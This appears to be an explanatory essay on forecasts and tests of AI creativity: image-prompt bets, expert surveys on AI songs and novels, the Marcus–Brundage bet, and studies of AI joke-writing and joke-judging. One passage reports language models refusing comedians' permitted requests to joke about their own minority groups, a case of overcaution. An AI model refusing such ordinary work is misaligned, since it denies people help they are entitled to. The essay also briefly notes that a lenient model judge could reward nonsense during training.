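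Alexander and Marcus differ mainly on what happens as prompts get longer. If Alexander is right, models should handle more and more details, and planning and checking should raise the number a lot. If Marcus is right, new combinations should keep producing simple errors, however many old ones developers fix. Both expect individual failures to disappear, so a better picture of the fox would not settle the question.

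Image models have continued to improve. A horse riding an astronaut had been a standard example of their mistakes since 2022, when Marcus used it in the title of an essay. Willison (2026), a programmer who has blogged about many of these systems, posted a picture someone had made with ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. The prompt asked for a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle. The picture showed all four in the right order, and the model added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS".

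Other results were less impressive. In October 2025 Willison described a comparison of seven image editors in which only one removed all the brown sweets from a glass bowl. In June 2026 Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite, a fast and cheap model, drew a crowded woodland fair and misspelled "Forest Festival" two ways. These are single pictures and small tests, so they can't show how often the best models of 2026 fail on long prompts. But the horse and its companions show that a model can now combine several unlikely relationships in one scene, the kind of thing DALL·E 2 could not do.

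### Why the forecast came true

Alexander originally expected a model to pass within a few months, but the first one that clearly did came out in March 2025, almost three years later. The bet gave him much more time than he thought he needed. In a comment on the result, Vitor concedes having been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and points out that Alexander would have lost a two-year bet.

Alexander was partly right about the cause. His guess that a better language model would solve most of the problems was close to what happened, since OpenAI succeeded by moving image generation into a language model. But he had predicted in *My Bet* that the solution would be a bigger and otherwise similar DALL·E, and GPT-4o's generator works differently. DALL·E 3 had used much better captions and still failed. Most earlier systems were diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually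 turn it into a picture. GPT-4o's generator produces a picture token by token, much as a language model writes a sentence, as Willison learned from the programmer Max Woolf. Some of Alexander's commenters had thought that following prompts exactly would take a completely new approach beyond language models, and they were more wrong than he was.

It also helped that anyone can see that a bell is missing from a llama's tail, and that a developer can write captions that teach a model where bells are. Alexander also had more evidence than one bad picture, because he had watched GPT-3 fix many of GPT-2's mistakes. His way of counting exaggerated the improvement, but the improvement was real.

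People disagreed for almost three years about whether the pictures met the bet's terms. The terms required every detail to be correct, but they didn't settle how orange a ball could be and still count as red, or whether a fox standing on an astronaut's hand counted as being held. One prompt, "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", didn't make clear whether the man or the cat was wearing the hat. These questions mattered most when the pictures were nearly right. In 2022 they made the difference between one success and three, and so decided whether Alexander had won. By June 2025 a strict judge could reject the stained glass and the basketball, and Alexander would still have won with the other three.

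## What did experts and betting markets expect of AI songs, novels and screenplays?

Researchers were putting dates on AI hit songs and bestselling novels six years before Alexander bet on a raven with a key. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, describe a survey from May and June 2016. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Among the 32 milestones they asked about were:

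- a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, with the system producing the complete audio file
- a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift
- a history essay that would get high grades in a high school class and pass plagiarism detectors
- a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list

The researchers estimated when each milestone would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. By this definition, a hit song can be feasible even if nobody ever releases one. That keeps business decisions out of the forecast but also makes it hard to check.

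Each person gave three points on a curve. Some named the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ(t)

The published date for each task is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 per cent. Counting from mid-2016, that takes 9.6 years for the essay (2026), 10.8 for the song imitating a named artist (2027), 11.4 for the Top 40 song (2027) and 33 for the bestseller (2049).

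### Was the bestseller due in 2049 or 2059?

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, put the 2016 forecast for a bestseller at 2059, ten years later than the original paper did, because they analysed the same answers by a different method. Each respondent's forecast is a curve defined by two numbers, a shape and a scale. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each number across all respondents and drew one curve from the results, instead of averaging the curves. They preferred this method because it is less sensitive to extreme answers and because earlier research had found it more accurate.

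The choice of method alone moves the bestseller forecast by ten years, and the raw answers also vary widely. Only 27 people answered the question. The 15 who named years gave a median of 30 years for an even chance, or 2046, but their answers ranged from 10 years to 90. The 12 who gave probabilities had medians of 20 per cent within 20 years and 62 per cent within 50. A straight line between those two points reaches 50 per cent after about 41 years, in 2057. The wording of the question therefore mattered about as much as the choice of method.

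### How the dates moved as models improved

Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in the autumn of 2019, some months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and received 524 responses, of which they could use 296 for forecasts. Their questions were stricter because a milestone now had to be "achieved and made public", so the song had to reach the Top 40 and the novel had to reach the best-seller list. They changed the essay to a ten-page paper for a college class and did not ask about imitating a named artist.

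Stricter conditions should have produced later dates, but the combined forecast for the bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, by the same method of calculation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent progress in language models may have been the reason. The median raw answers are less tidy:

| Milestone | Years to an even chance, 2016 | Years to an even chance, 2019 | Chance within ten years, 2016 | Chance within ten years, 2019 |
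|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song | 10 | 5.5 | 28% | 60% |
| History essay | 7 | 10 | 25% | 85% |
| Bestseller | 30 | 15 | 1% | 20% |

Each figure comes from a group of 11 to 22 people, and separate groups gave the years and the probabilities. In 2016, the group naming years expected an even chance of a good essay within seven years, while the group giving probabilities put the chance at only 25 per cent within ten. In 2019, one group gave the hit song an even chance in five and a half years, and the other gave it 15 per cent within five. The essay's expected date slipped by three years, perhaps because a college paper is harder, even though its estimated chance of arriving within a decade more than tripled.

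The 25-year change in the bestseller forecast was also not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues found a significant change for only three milestones, none of them creative, and on only one of their two tests. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Across all the milestones, those people had not become more optimistic, and the ones who named years had, if anything, moved their dates later. So the bestseller forecast may have changed as much because different people answered in 2019 as because language models had impressed them.

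The evidence is better for the period when ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts surveyed about 700 researchers in 2022, some months before ChatGPT's launch, and repeated nearly the same questions in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the second survey. It drew responses from 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, 15 per cent of those reached, and each task received around 250 estimates. The definition of "feasible" and the averaging of curves were the same as in 2016.

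The new forecast gave AI an even chance of producing a convincing imitation of a particular artist by 2028. It also put the school essay and the Top 40 song less than ten years away. Among the creative tasks, the forecast for the bestseller again changed the most. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait shrank by more than half in fourteen months, which moved the expected date to about 2030.

An appendix to the 2023 survey compares the two years' answers task by task:

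| Task | How much sooner in 2023 than in 2022 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bestseller | 6.1 years | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Top 40 song | 2.6 years | −1.2 to 6.5 |
| Song like a named artist's | 2.4 years | −0.5 to 5.2 |
| School essay | 1.2 years | −0.2 to 2.7 |
| Publishable mathematical theorems | −0.1 years | −7.4 to 7.2 |

Only the interval for the bestseller excludes zero. It was also the strongest result among the 32 tasks in both surveys, though with 32 comparisons one or two will look convincing by chance. The forecast for the average task moved by just one year. Researchers expected the bestseller much sooner in the second survey, but their forecasts for proving theorems stayed about the same. This may be because ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and anyone could see it write fluent prose and then get a sum wrong.

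### Scoring the early dates

Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, using the Brier score. If pᵢ is the probability that forecasters gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score over N events is

B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A 10 per cent forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, which is only slightly better. By Levermore's count, they had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be reached by then, and ten were. Their score would have been worse if every forecast date had been 1.5 times nearer or further away.

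Levermore also shuffled the dates at random among the milestones, and the score worsened to 0.31. This was only one shuffle, but it suggests the researchers knew something about which abilities would come first. Their main errors were underestimating progress in writing and programming and overestimating it in game-playing and robotics.

Levermore judged that AI had not yet reached any of the four milestones listed above. This didn't count against the forecasts for the songs and the bestseller, whose dates were still years away. Levermore made that judgement about the essay three months after ChatGPT came out, whereas Ajeya Cotra counted ChatGPT and GPT-4 as successes, which would put the essay about three years ahead of the date forecast in the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues had already written in June 2022 that the essay might be feasible, but that they knew of nobody who had tested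 a recent model on it. Levermore counted only what labs had publicly shown, which is a reasonable way to score the survey but a narrower condition than the one the researchers were given. Since people can disagree about a school essay, it will be much harder to settle whether a novel is "good enough" to be a bestseller.

### AI songs on the charts

Music charts seem to avoid this difficulty, because a song is either on the chart or not. AI-made songs began to appear on Billboard's specialist charts in late 2025. In November, "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated country act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Country Digital Song Sales. That chart counts paid downloads in a single genre, and few people still buy downloads, so about 3,000 sales were enough. Around the same time, Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer, entered the radio chart Adult R&B Airplay.

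Neither song was then on the Hot 100, Billboard's main chart, which combines streaming, radio play and sales across all genres. "US Top 40" most naturally means the top forty places on the Hot 100, and a song needs a far larger audience than 3,000 buyers to reach them. A number one on a specialist chart is therefore weak evidence that AI has reached the milestone, even though the headline "AI song tops Billboard chart" is true.

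It is also unclear whether Monet's song counts as an AI song or as a collaboration between a person and an AI. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics, and the song generator Suno supplies the music and the voice. The survey described a system that outputs the complete song as an audio file, which Suno does, but it didn't specify whether a person could write the lyrics first or choose the best of many versions afterwards.

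Charts also have rules about which songs are eligible. In January 2026 "Jag vet, du är inte min", credited to a singer called Jacub, was the most-streamed song on Spotify in Sweden, but the industry body IFPI Sweden kept it off the official national chart because AI had generated most of it. A case like this would effectively count as a success under the 2016 and 2023 surveys, which asked about a song good enough to reach a chart, but not under the 2019 wording, which required the song to reach it. If every chart adopted the Swedish rule, the 2019 forecast could never come true, however good the songs became.

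A chart entry is also weak evidence of how good AI songs usually are. Suppose only one AI song in a million is good enough to be a hit. If people release a million of them, the best-of-n formula gives a 63 per cent chance that at least one is good enough, and listeners will find it. Someone who generates a single song for a wedding will probably get something closer to the average.

### What a price on an AI bestseller would mean

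A betting market on an AI bestseller has to put a price on several things at once. Someone must be able to produce a good enough book, a publisher must be willing to issue it, somebody must admit that a machine wrote it, and enough people must buy it in the same week to put it on the list. Take an 80 per cent chance that a lab could produce the book, a 30 per cent chance that anyone then publishes one openly, and a 25 per cent chance that it sells well enough. The chance of a publicly known AI bestseller is

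0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 6 per cent

These numbers are invented, but they show that a researcher could call an AI bestseller very probably feasible and a trader could sensibly pay six cents for a contract that might pay out a dollar, without contradicting each other. For the same reason, a fall in the contract's price might mean only that publishers had become warier of AI.

The opposite error is also possible. A famous author could publish a machine-written novel under their own name, and it could sell on their reputation. Traders would probably never find out, and if they did, the sales would be evidence mainly about the author's readers. The 2016 question avoided this problem by asking only whether AI could write a book good enough to make the list. But forecasters couldn't be sure how good that is, since some books on the list are very well written and others are there because of who wrote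 them.

### Mathematics came sooner

The 2023 survey added a task in which an AI system would be given a list of famous open problems in mathematics and have to solve one without further human input. The list could include the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Researchers gave AI an even chance of succeeding by 2050, 27 years after the survey. They gave it an even chance of routinely proving theorems worthy of top journals within 22 years. Both forecast dates were much later than those for the hit song, the imitation of Taylor Swift and the bestseller.

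Less than three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

The researchers expected a convincing Taylor Swift song more than twenty years before a famous theorem, but the actual gap was at most a few years. They may still have been right that songs would come first, because AI songs were drawing large audiences before September 2026, and a lab may well have been able to imitate a particular singer by then. They are more likely to have been wrong about the order for the bestseller, which they forecast for 2030, though nobody can rule out that a lab could already have written one.

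Experts also made this mistake before ChatGPT. In 2016 they expected AI to write a bestseller in 33 years, match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition in 33.8, and prove publishable theorems in 43.4. By 2023 the expected gap between the bestseller and the theorems had grown from about ten years to about fifteen, just as AI was about to close it.

One likely reason is that researchers judged a task's difficulty by how few people can do it. Thousands of people have written a bestseller, but hardly anyone can solve a maths problem that has stayed open for a century. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which existing job would be among the last for AI to take over, 91 answers fell under computing and mathematics and 39 under arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. But the respondents were AI researchers, and some of them presumably named their own job.

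How rare a skill is among people turned out to be a poor guide to AI's progress. Proofs can be checked, so developers can have a system make a huge number of attempts and train it on the ones that work. A model can also write a thousand opening chapters in an afternoon, but someone has to read them to judge which are good. In 2023 this advantage of mathematics was easy to miss, because the models people could try were visibly better at verse than at algebra.

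The survey's dates did not fit together well. The same researchers, taken together, gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, three years before the date for the unsolved problem. The two forecasts could still be consistent, because a machine could outperform every mathematician without solving a problem that had defeated them all. But different groups answered the two questions, and nobody had to make the answers agree.

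One could also fairly object that the tasks aren't comparable, because a Millennium Prize problem is among the hardest things in mathematics, while a bestseller isn't among the hardest things in literature. A closer equivalent would be a novel that people still read in a hundred years, which no survey asked about. This objection makes the forecasting error look larger, since AI reached the top of mathematics sooner than researchers expected it to reach the middle of literature.

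### The Marcus–Brundage bet

One bet sets a higher standard for books and films. Gary Marcus made it on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Seven of the tasks are things that ordinary adults or trained professionals can do, or technical work of a similar kind. AI must:

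- watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists and know when to laugh
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without inventions
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

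The other three are much harder. AI must write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all "with little or no human involvement".

The stakes are ten to one. If Brundage loses, $20,000 goes to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Brundage wins, $2,000 goes to one that Brundage chooses. Both men have promised to give their money away whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charities. Even so, Brundage is risking control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000, which is a good deal only if the chance of winning is above

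20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91 per cent

Marcus needs only a 9 per cent chance of being right to break even on average, so he could have accepted the bet with almost any degree of confidence. He and Brundage added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. We can infer from them that Brundage was very confident.

They also say surprisingly little about AI novels and films. If all ten tasks were equally likely and independent, each would need a probability p of about 89 per cent for Brundage to have a 91 per cent chance of winning:

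p¹⁰ + 10p⁹(1 − p) + 45p⁸(1 − p)² ≈ 0.91

That would be extraordinary confidence in a Pulitzer-calibre novel. But if Brundage was certain of the seven easier tasks, he would need only one of the three prize-calibre tasks, and a 55 per cent chance of each would be enough, because 1 − 0.45³ is also about 91 per cent. He could win without either of the two artistic tasks, so someone who thought good AI novels and screenplays were impossible could still take the bet if they were almost sure of the other eight.

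As in the surveys, the test is whether the work is feasible, not whether a machine wins a prize. Marcus and Brundage suggest a budget of about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. A task can count even if nobody has tried it by the deadline, so it doesn't matter if the work has no publisher or a prize committee won't accept entries by machines. But a panel of judges has to decide what "Pulitzer-caliber" means, perhaps for a book that doesn't exist. Real prizes are an uncertain guide, since a jury picks one winner from a particular year's books and may pass over others just as good.

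The terms on human help are also open to argument. They allow some tailoring of a system to a task, on the grounds that nobody could write a great screenplay without having seen a film, but the writing itself must involve little or no human effort. In ten weeks, a skilled editor could improve a manuscript a great deal. The terms seem to allow the editor to spend that time preparing the system, but if they spend it choosing among fifty drafts, the judges will have to decide whether the book still counts as the AI's work.

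With a year to go, mathematical results from 2026 have improved Brundage's chances. The Navier–Stokes proof came in a form that a computer could check, so translating published proofs into that form looks very achievable. The judges might even count such a result as a Nobel-calibre discovery, though there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and the terms call for a scientific discovery. If they did, Brundage could win even if AI failed at both the novel and the screenplay, as long as it completed everything else. The judges may take months to decide, so the outcome might not be known until well into 2028.

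## Have AI jokes become funnier?

Marcus and Brundage's bet lists knowing when to laugh at a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay as separate tasks. Explaining a joke, picking the funnier of two jokes and writing a new one should also be treated as separate tasks, because a model's success at one is weak evidence about the others. Many people, for example, can explain why a joke works but couldn't have written it.

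### Explaining jokes and choosing between them

In 2022 Google researchers published examples of PaLM, a large language model, explaining jokes. Such examples are impressive because an explanation looks like proof that the model understood the joke. However, *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović et al., 2022) describes that work as a "qualitative exploration". The examples did not show how often PaLM would succeed.

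Hessel and colleagues built a test that could measure this. Each week the New Yorker magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in suggestions, sometimes thousands of them. Editors choose three finalists. From 704 of these cartoons the researchers made three tasks:

- Matching: pick the caption that belongs to the cartoon from a list of five, where the other four were finalists for other cartoons
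- Ranking: pick the better of two captions written for the same cartoon
- Explaining: write a few sentences for a friend who doesn't get the joke

OpenAI's models read descriptions of the cartoons that people had written, along with five worked examples. Three people did the first two tasks while looking at the cartoons themselves. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| | Matching | Ranking (readers' favourites) | Ranking (editors' choices) |
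|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-3 | 57.2 | 55.1 | 54.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4 | 84.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| People | 94.0 | 83.7 | 64.6 |

GPT-4 predicted the editors' choices slightly better than the three people did. But Hessel and colleagues trained a smaller model on the captions alone, with no information about the cartoons, and it was right 64.5 per cent of the time. A model can therefore match people at this task by using patterns in how finalists' captions tend to sound, without knowing what the joke is about.

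For the third task, raters compared pairs of explanations. They preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3's 93 per cent of the time, but preferred a human's to GPT-4's 68 per cent of the time. GPT-4's errors were often about the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a man in a cave, and in the caption one of them expresses a dislike of modern architecture. GPT-4's explanation identified the hole as the modern architecture.

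AI models still could not explain jokes reliably in 2025. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) tested models on 600 jokes of four types, from traditional puns to topical jokes, and no model could consistently explain any type correctly. The models had probably seen most of the jokes in training, which should have made the task easier.

### ChatGPT's 25 jokes

ChatGPT's early jokes show how misleading a single sample can be. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from it in January 2023, using ten wordings of the request and starting a new conversation each time. Over 90 per cent were the same 25 jokes, all of which were already on the internet. The most common, told 140 times, was about a scarecrow who wins an award for being "outstanding in his field".

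Someone who asked ChatGPT for one joke would have seen a competent pun and might have thought ChatGPT had written it. They would probably not have discovered the mistake by asking again, because the counts that Jentzsch and Kersting list imply that two requests would have produced the same joke only about 8 per cent of the time. With ten requests, the chance of at least one repeat would have been about 97 per cent.

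ChatGPT was much better at explaining these jokes than at inventing new ones. It gave sound explanations for 23 of the 25, but it also explained jokes that didn't work. In one of its few original jokes, a cookie went to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". When Jentzsch and Kersting asked why that was funny, ChatGPT claimed the phrase was a pun on "categorized". Someone who had seen only its explanation of the scarecrow joke would have had no reason to expect this.

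*Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) offers a possible reason for the gap. In its experiments, language models struggled to write humour but beat paid crowd-workers at removing it from a text. A model trained to predict likely words is well suited to replacing a strange twist with something sensible, but writing a joke requires a continuation that is unlikely and still makes sense.

### The same model against amateurs and professionals

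A few months later, ChatGPT looked far funnier. In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) gave the GPT-3.5 version nine specific tasks instead of an open request. It had to make up a funny phrase for an acronym such as C.O.W., name a little-known room in the White House, or describe a friend's terrible singing. It wrote 20 answers to each. For comparison, 105 Americans recruited online wrote one answer each, not counting 18 people who were excluded because they admitted to copying.

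Another 200 people then rated a selection of the answers blind, chosen at random to rule out cherry-picking. On a scale from 0 to 6, ChatGPT averaged 2.63 and the human writers 2.20. ChatGPT did better than 63 per cent of the writers on the fill-in-the-blank questions, 73 per cent on the acronyms and 87 per cent on the insults. But the human standard was modest, because the writers were ordinary people paid $2.58 for the whole questionnaire. Both averages were also below the middle of the scale.

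In a second experiment, Gorenz and Schwarz showed ChatGPT 50 local-news headlines from the satirical newspaper The Onion and asked for 20 more in the same style. In a blind comparison, 217 students rated The Onion's headlines 2.49 on average and ChatGPT's 2.37. The difference was not statistically significant, but the two may still not be equally funny, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a lead of about 0.04 for ChatGPT to one of 0.28 for The Onion. Overall, 49 per cent of the students preferred The Onion's headlines and 37 per cent preferred ChatGPT's. However, the highest-rated headline was ChatGPT's, about a local man who discovers a new emotion and can't describe it.

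Both teams used versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, so its apparent progress between the two papers came mostly from differences in prompting. Gorenz and Schwarz also make this point, arguing that a vague request for a joke invites stock answers. But Jentzsch and Kersting asked for jokes as an ordinary user would, so their result is the better guide to what such a user would have got.

Professional comedians were harder to please. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues ran three-hour workshops with 20 of them, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online later that year. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing with a language model, aiming for material they would be comfortable performing. They then filled in a questionnaire that scores creative tools from 0 to 100, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. The average score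 was 54.6.

Most of the 20 comedians enjoyed the session but weren't proud of what they had written. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". They also complained that the models refused requests involving minority groups, even when the comedians belonged to those groups and wanted to joke about their own lives. The refusals were partly a result of post-training, which had taught the models to avoid anything that might offend. Since all 20 already used AI in their work, comedians in general might have been even less impressed.

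These complaints are compatible with the good ratings for ChatGPT's headlines. A student rating one line at a time can't tell that the next 50 will be much the same, but a comedian has to fill a show and needs a distinctive voice. The comedians also had to direct the model themselves, and the workshops didn't use more elaborate prompting methods that might have produced better material.

The average score rose from 50 in August to 60 in December, but this is weak evidence of progress. With ten people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of 27. The December group also consisted of different people, who chose their own models and worked from home.

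### Models in a Japanese comedy game

*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared newer models with people who write jokes for fun. It used oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players reply to a topic with a punchline. The researchers took 100 text topics and 100 picture topics from two oogiri websites. For each topic, they collected the human answers with the most votes, an average number and the fewest. They added one answer from each of three models, a deliberately serious answer, and a popular answer to an unrelated topic.

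Four native Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 on six qualities, three of which are shown here. The "empathy" rating measured how relatable the answer was, not whether its author felt anything.

| Answer | Funniness | Novelty | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.63 | 2.62 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.32 | 2.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.28 | 1.86 |
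| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.23 | 1.83 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.14 | 1.51 |
| Serious answer | 0.98 | 1.37 | 2.02 |
| Answer to another topic | 0.68 | 2.38 | 0.73 |

All three models scored between the low and middle human answers. Gemini was 84 per cent of the way from low to middle, GPT-4.1 57 per cent and Claude 40 per cent. The top human answers are a much tougher comparison than they look, because each was chosen from at least ten entries, and often more than a hundred, while each model had one try. Gemini nearly matched the middle answers, which are a better measure of an ordinary player.

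The models fell further short of the winning human answers on empathy than on novelty, clarity, relevance or intelligence. One topic was a line to say while tearing up a coupon. The winning answer was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" GPT-4.1's answer was a question about whether the coupon now had zero calories. Raters gave the human answer 2.00 for funniness and GPT-4.1's 0.75. Both are unexpected, but only the human answer describes an awkward situation that the reader can recognise.

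Sakabe and colleagues also had the models rate the answers. Funniness was most closely tied to empathy in people's ratings and to novelty in the models'. People gave the answers borrowed from other topics 0.68 on average, since they made no sense, but Gemini gave them 3.29, almost as high as its 3.36 for the winning human answers. GPT-4.1 rated all three models' answers above the best human ones. A developer who used such a model as a judge to train a funnier one could reward nonsensical answers.

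### How pairwise wins become a ranking

Judging jokes is easier when the judge only has to choose the funnier of two. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used this method to compare nine models. Each model wrote a joke for each of 400 varied prompts, and a model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, compared the jokes in pairs. With 36 pairs of models, this made 14,400 comparisons. A second tournament used 300 news headlines.

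The Bradley–Terry model turns these wins and losses into one rating per competitor. If model i has rating Rᵢ and model j has rating Rⱼ, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 120 points gives the better model a 67 per cent chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91 per cent. A computer looks for the ratings that make the actual results most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, it maximises

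Σ wᵢⱼ log P(i beats j)

Suppose that models A, B and C meet 90 times in each pairing. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 60 times. The first two results suggest that A is 120 points above B and B is 120 points above C, which would put A 240 points above C. A should then beat C about 72 times, but it won only 60. No set of ratings fits all three results exactly, so the method finds the best compromise, which is 1081 for A, 1000 for B and 919 for C. With these ratings, A should beat B about 55 times and C about 65 times, which matches A's actual total of 120 wins.

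Here are the ratings that Ajayi and Mitra obtained, with the average fixed at 1000:

| Model | Varied prompts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1315 | 1308 |
| Kimi K2 | 1242 | 1157 |
| HumorGen-7B | 1098 | 1093 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1054 | 1038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1024 | 1115 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 1010 | 1015 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 943 | 977 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 792 | 761 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 524 | 537 |

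HumorGen-7B has 7 billion parameters, but it came third and fourth, ahead of GPT OSS, which has about 120 billion. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model of the same size as HumorGen, came last both times. By the formula, HumorGen would beat Qwen 96 per cent of the time on the varied prompts. HumorGen's advantage is extra training on humour, so one small model's bad jokes don't show that all small models must write bad ones. However, Ajayi and Mitra built HumorGen themselves. It would also still lose to GPT-5 in about 78 per cent of comparisons.

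The oogiri results give reason to distrust a ranking by a model judge. Ajayi and Mitra repeated the comparisons with a second judge, which agreed with the first 83 per cent of the time, but two models can share a bias. They also had three people compare 90 pairs of jokes. The Llama judge agreed with the people about as much as they agreed with one another, which wasn't much. This gives some reassurance about comparisons between models, but it can't show whether the judge would be fair to human comedians, because the tournament didn't include any.

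Bradley–Terry ratings are also purely relative, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predicted results unchanged. The nine models' average rating would still be 1000 if they all became twice as funny, and a model could rank first even if people found none of its jokes funny.

### Are models better at recognising a good joke?

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested AI's judgement of humour with the party game Cards Against Humanity, in which a player completes a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. The researchers took 4,947 rounds that people had played online and gave each round twice to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, shuffling the cards in between. The models picked the same card as the human player between 13 and 18 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected from random guessing.

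Each round records one player's choice, and another player might well have chosen differently, so those scores may be less bad than they look. A better comparison is a simple method that picks whichever card is most popular in general. It matched the human choice 19 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models.

The models agreed with one another between 21 and 45 per cent of the time, more often than they agreed with people. Part of this agreement came from a shared tendency to choose crude cards. Cards about the body made up 31 to 40 per cent of the choices of every model except GPT-5.2, compared with 21 per cent for people. The models' choices also depended on the order of the cards, which has nothing to do with humour. DeepSeek's model favoured the third card in the list and Grok favoured the last.

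Models can improve a lot at choosing jokes when developers train them for it. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) returned to the New Yorker contest. The team, based mainly at Koç University in Istanbul, included Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor. They further trained Qwen models on guides to caption writing and discussions among caption writers. They then trained them on worked examples of describing the scene, identifying what is odd about it and looking for the caption that makes sense of the oddity. For a cartoon of a giant amoeba on a plane, for example, the right caption is a complaint that the amoeba should have bought two seats.

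The last stage was reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward for choosing the right caption, and an additional one if its reasoning mentioned the important parts of the picture and followed caption writers' advice on style. This was possible because the contest had already recorded which captions people preferred, making the choice a checkable task. The scores are again percentages:

| | Matching | Ranking | About 10th against 1,000th | About 30th against 300th |
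|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert caption writer | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Non-experts | 53.0 | 65.6 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 83.3 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen 72B, before | 56.0 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 72B, after | 69.3 | 76.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 |

The training raised the model's ranking score by more than 20 points, putting it above both o3 and the non-experts. Asking a smaller Qwen model to reason step by step, without any new training, helped much less. When both captions were fairly good (last column), the trained model and the non-experts did no better than chance, and the expert did worse. This suggests that the crowd's ranking of such captions is close to arbitrary.

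The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026) asks whether a model that understands humour will be able to write it. Hessel and colleagues suggested a plausible method in their earlier work, in which a model writes many captions and a ranking model rewards the best. These results suggest that a ranking model could reject the bad captions but couldn't find the best among the good ones. The method would also start from a finished drawing, whereas the cartoonist Sandra Bell-Lundy, quoted in The Daily Cartoonist, says that in a comic "the idea and the art inform each other".

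### AI on stage

All these tests use written jokes, but much of comedy depends on delivery. Gorenz and Schwarz cite earlier research in which people found the same written jokes funnier when they believed Chris Rock had told them. A stand-up also has to judge when to pause and when to abandon a line that isn't working, which depends on the audience.

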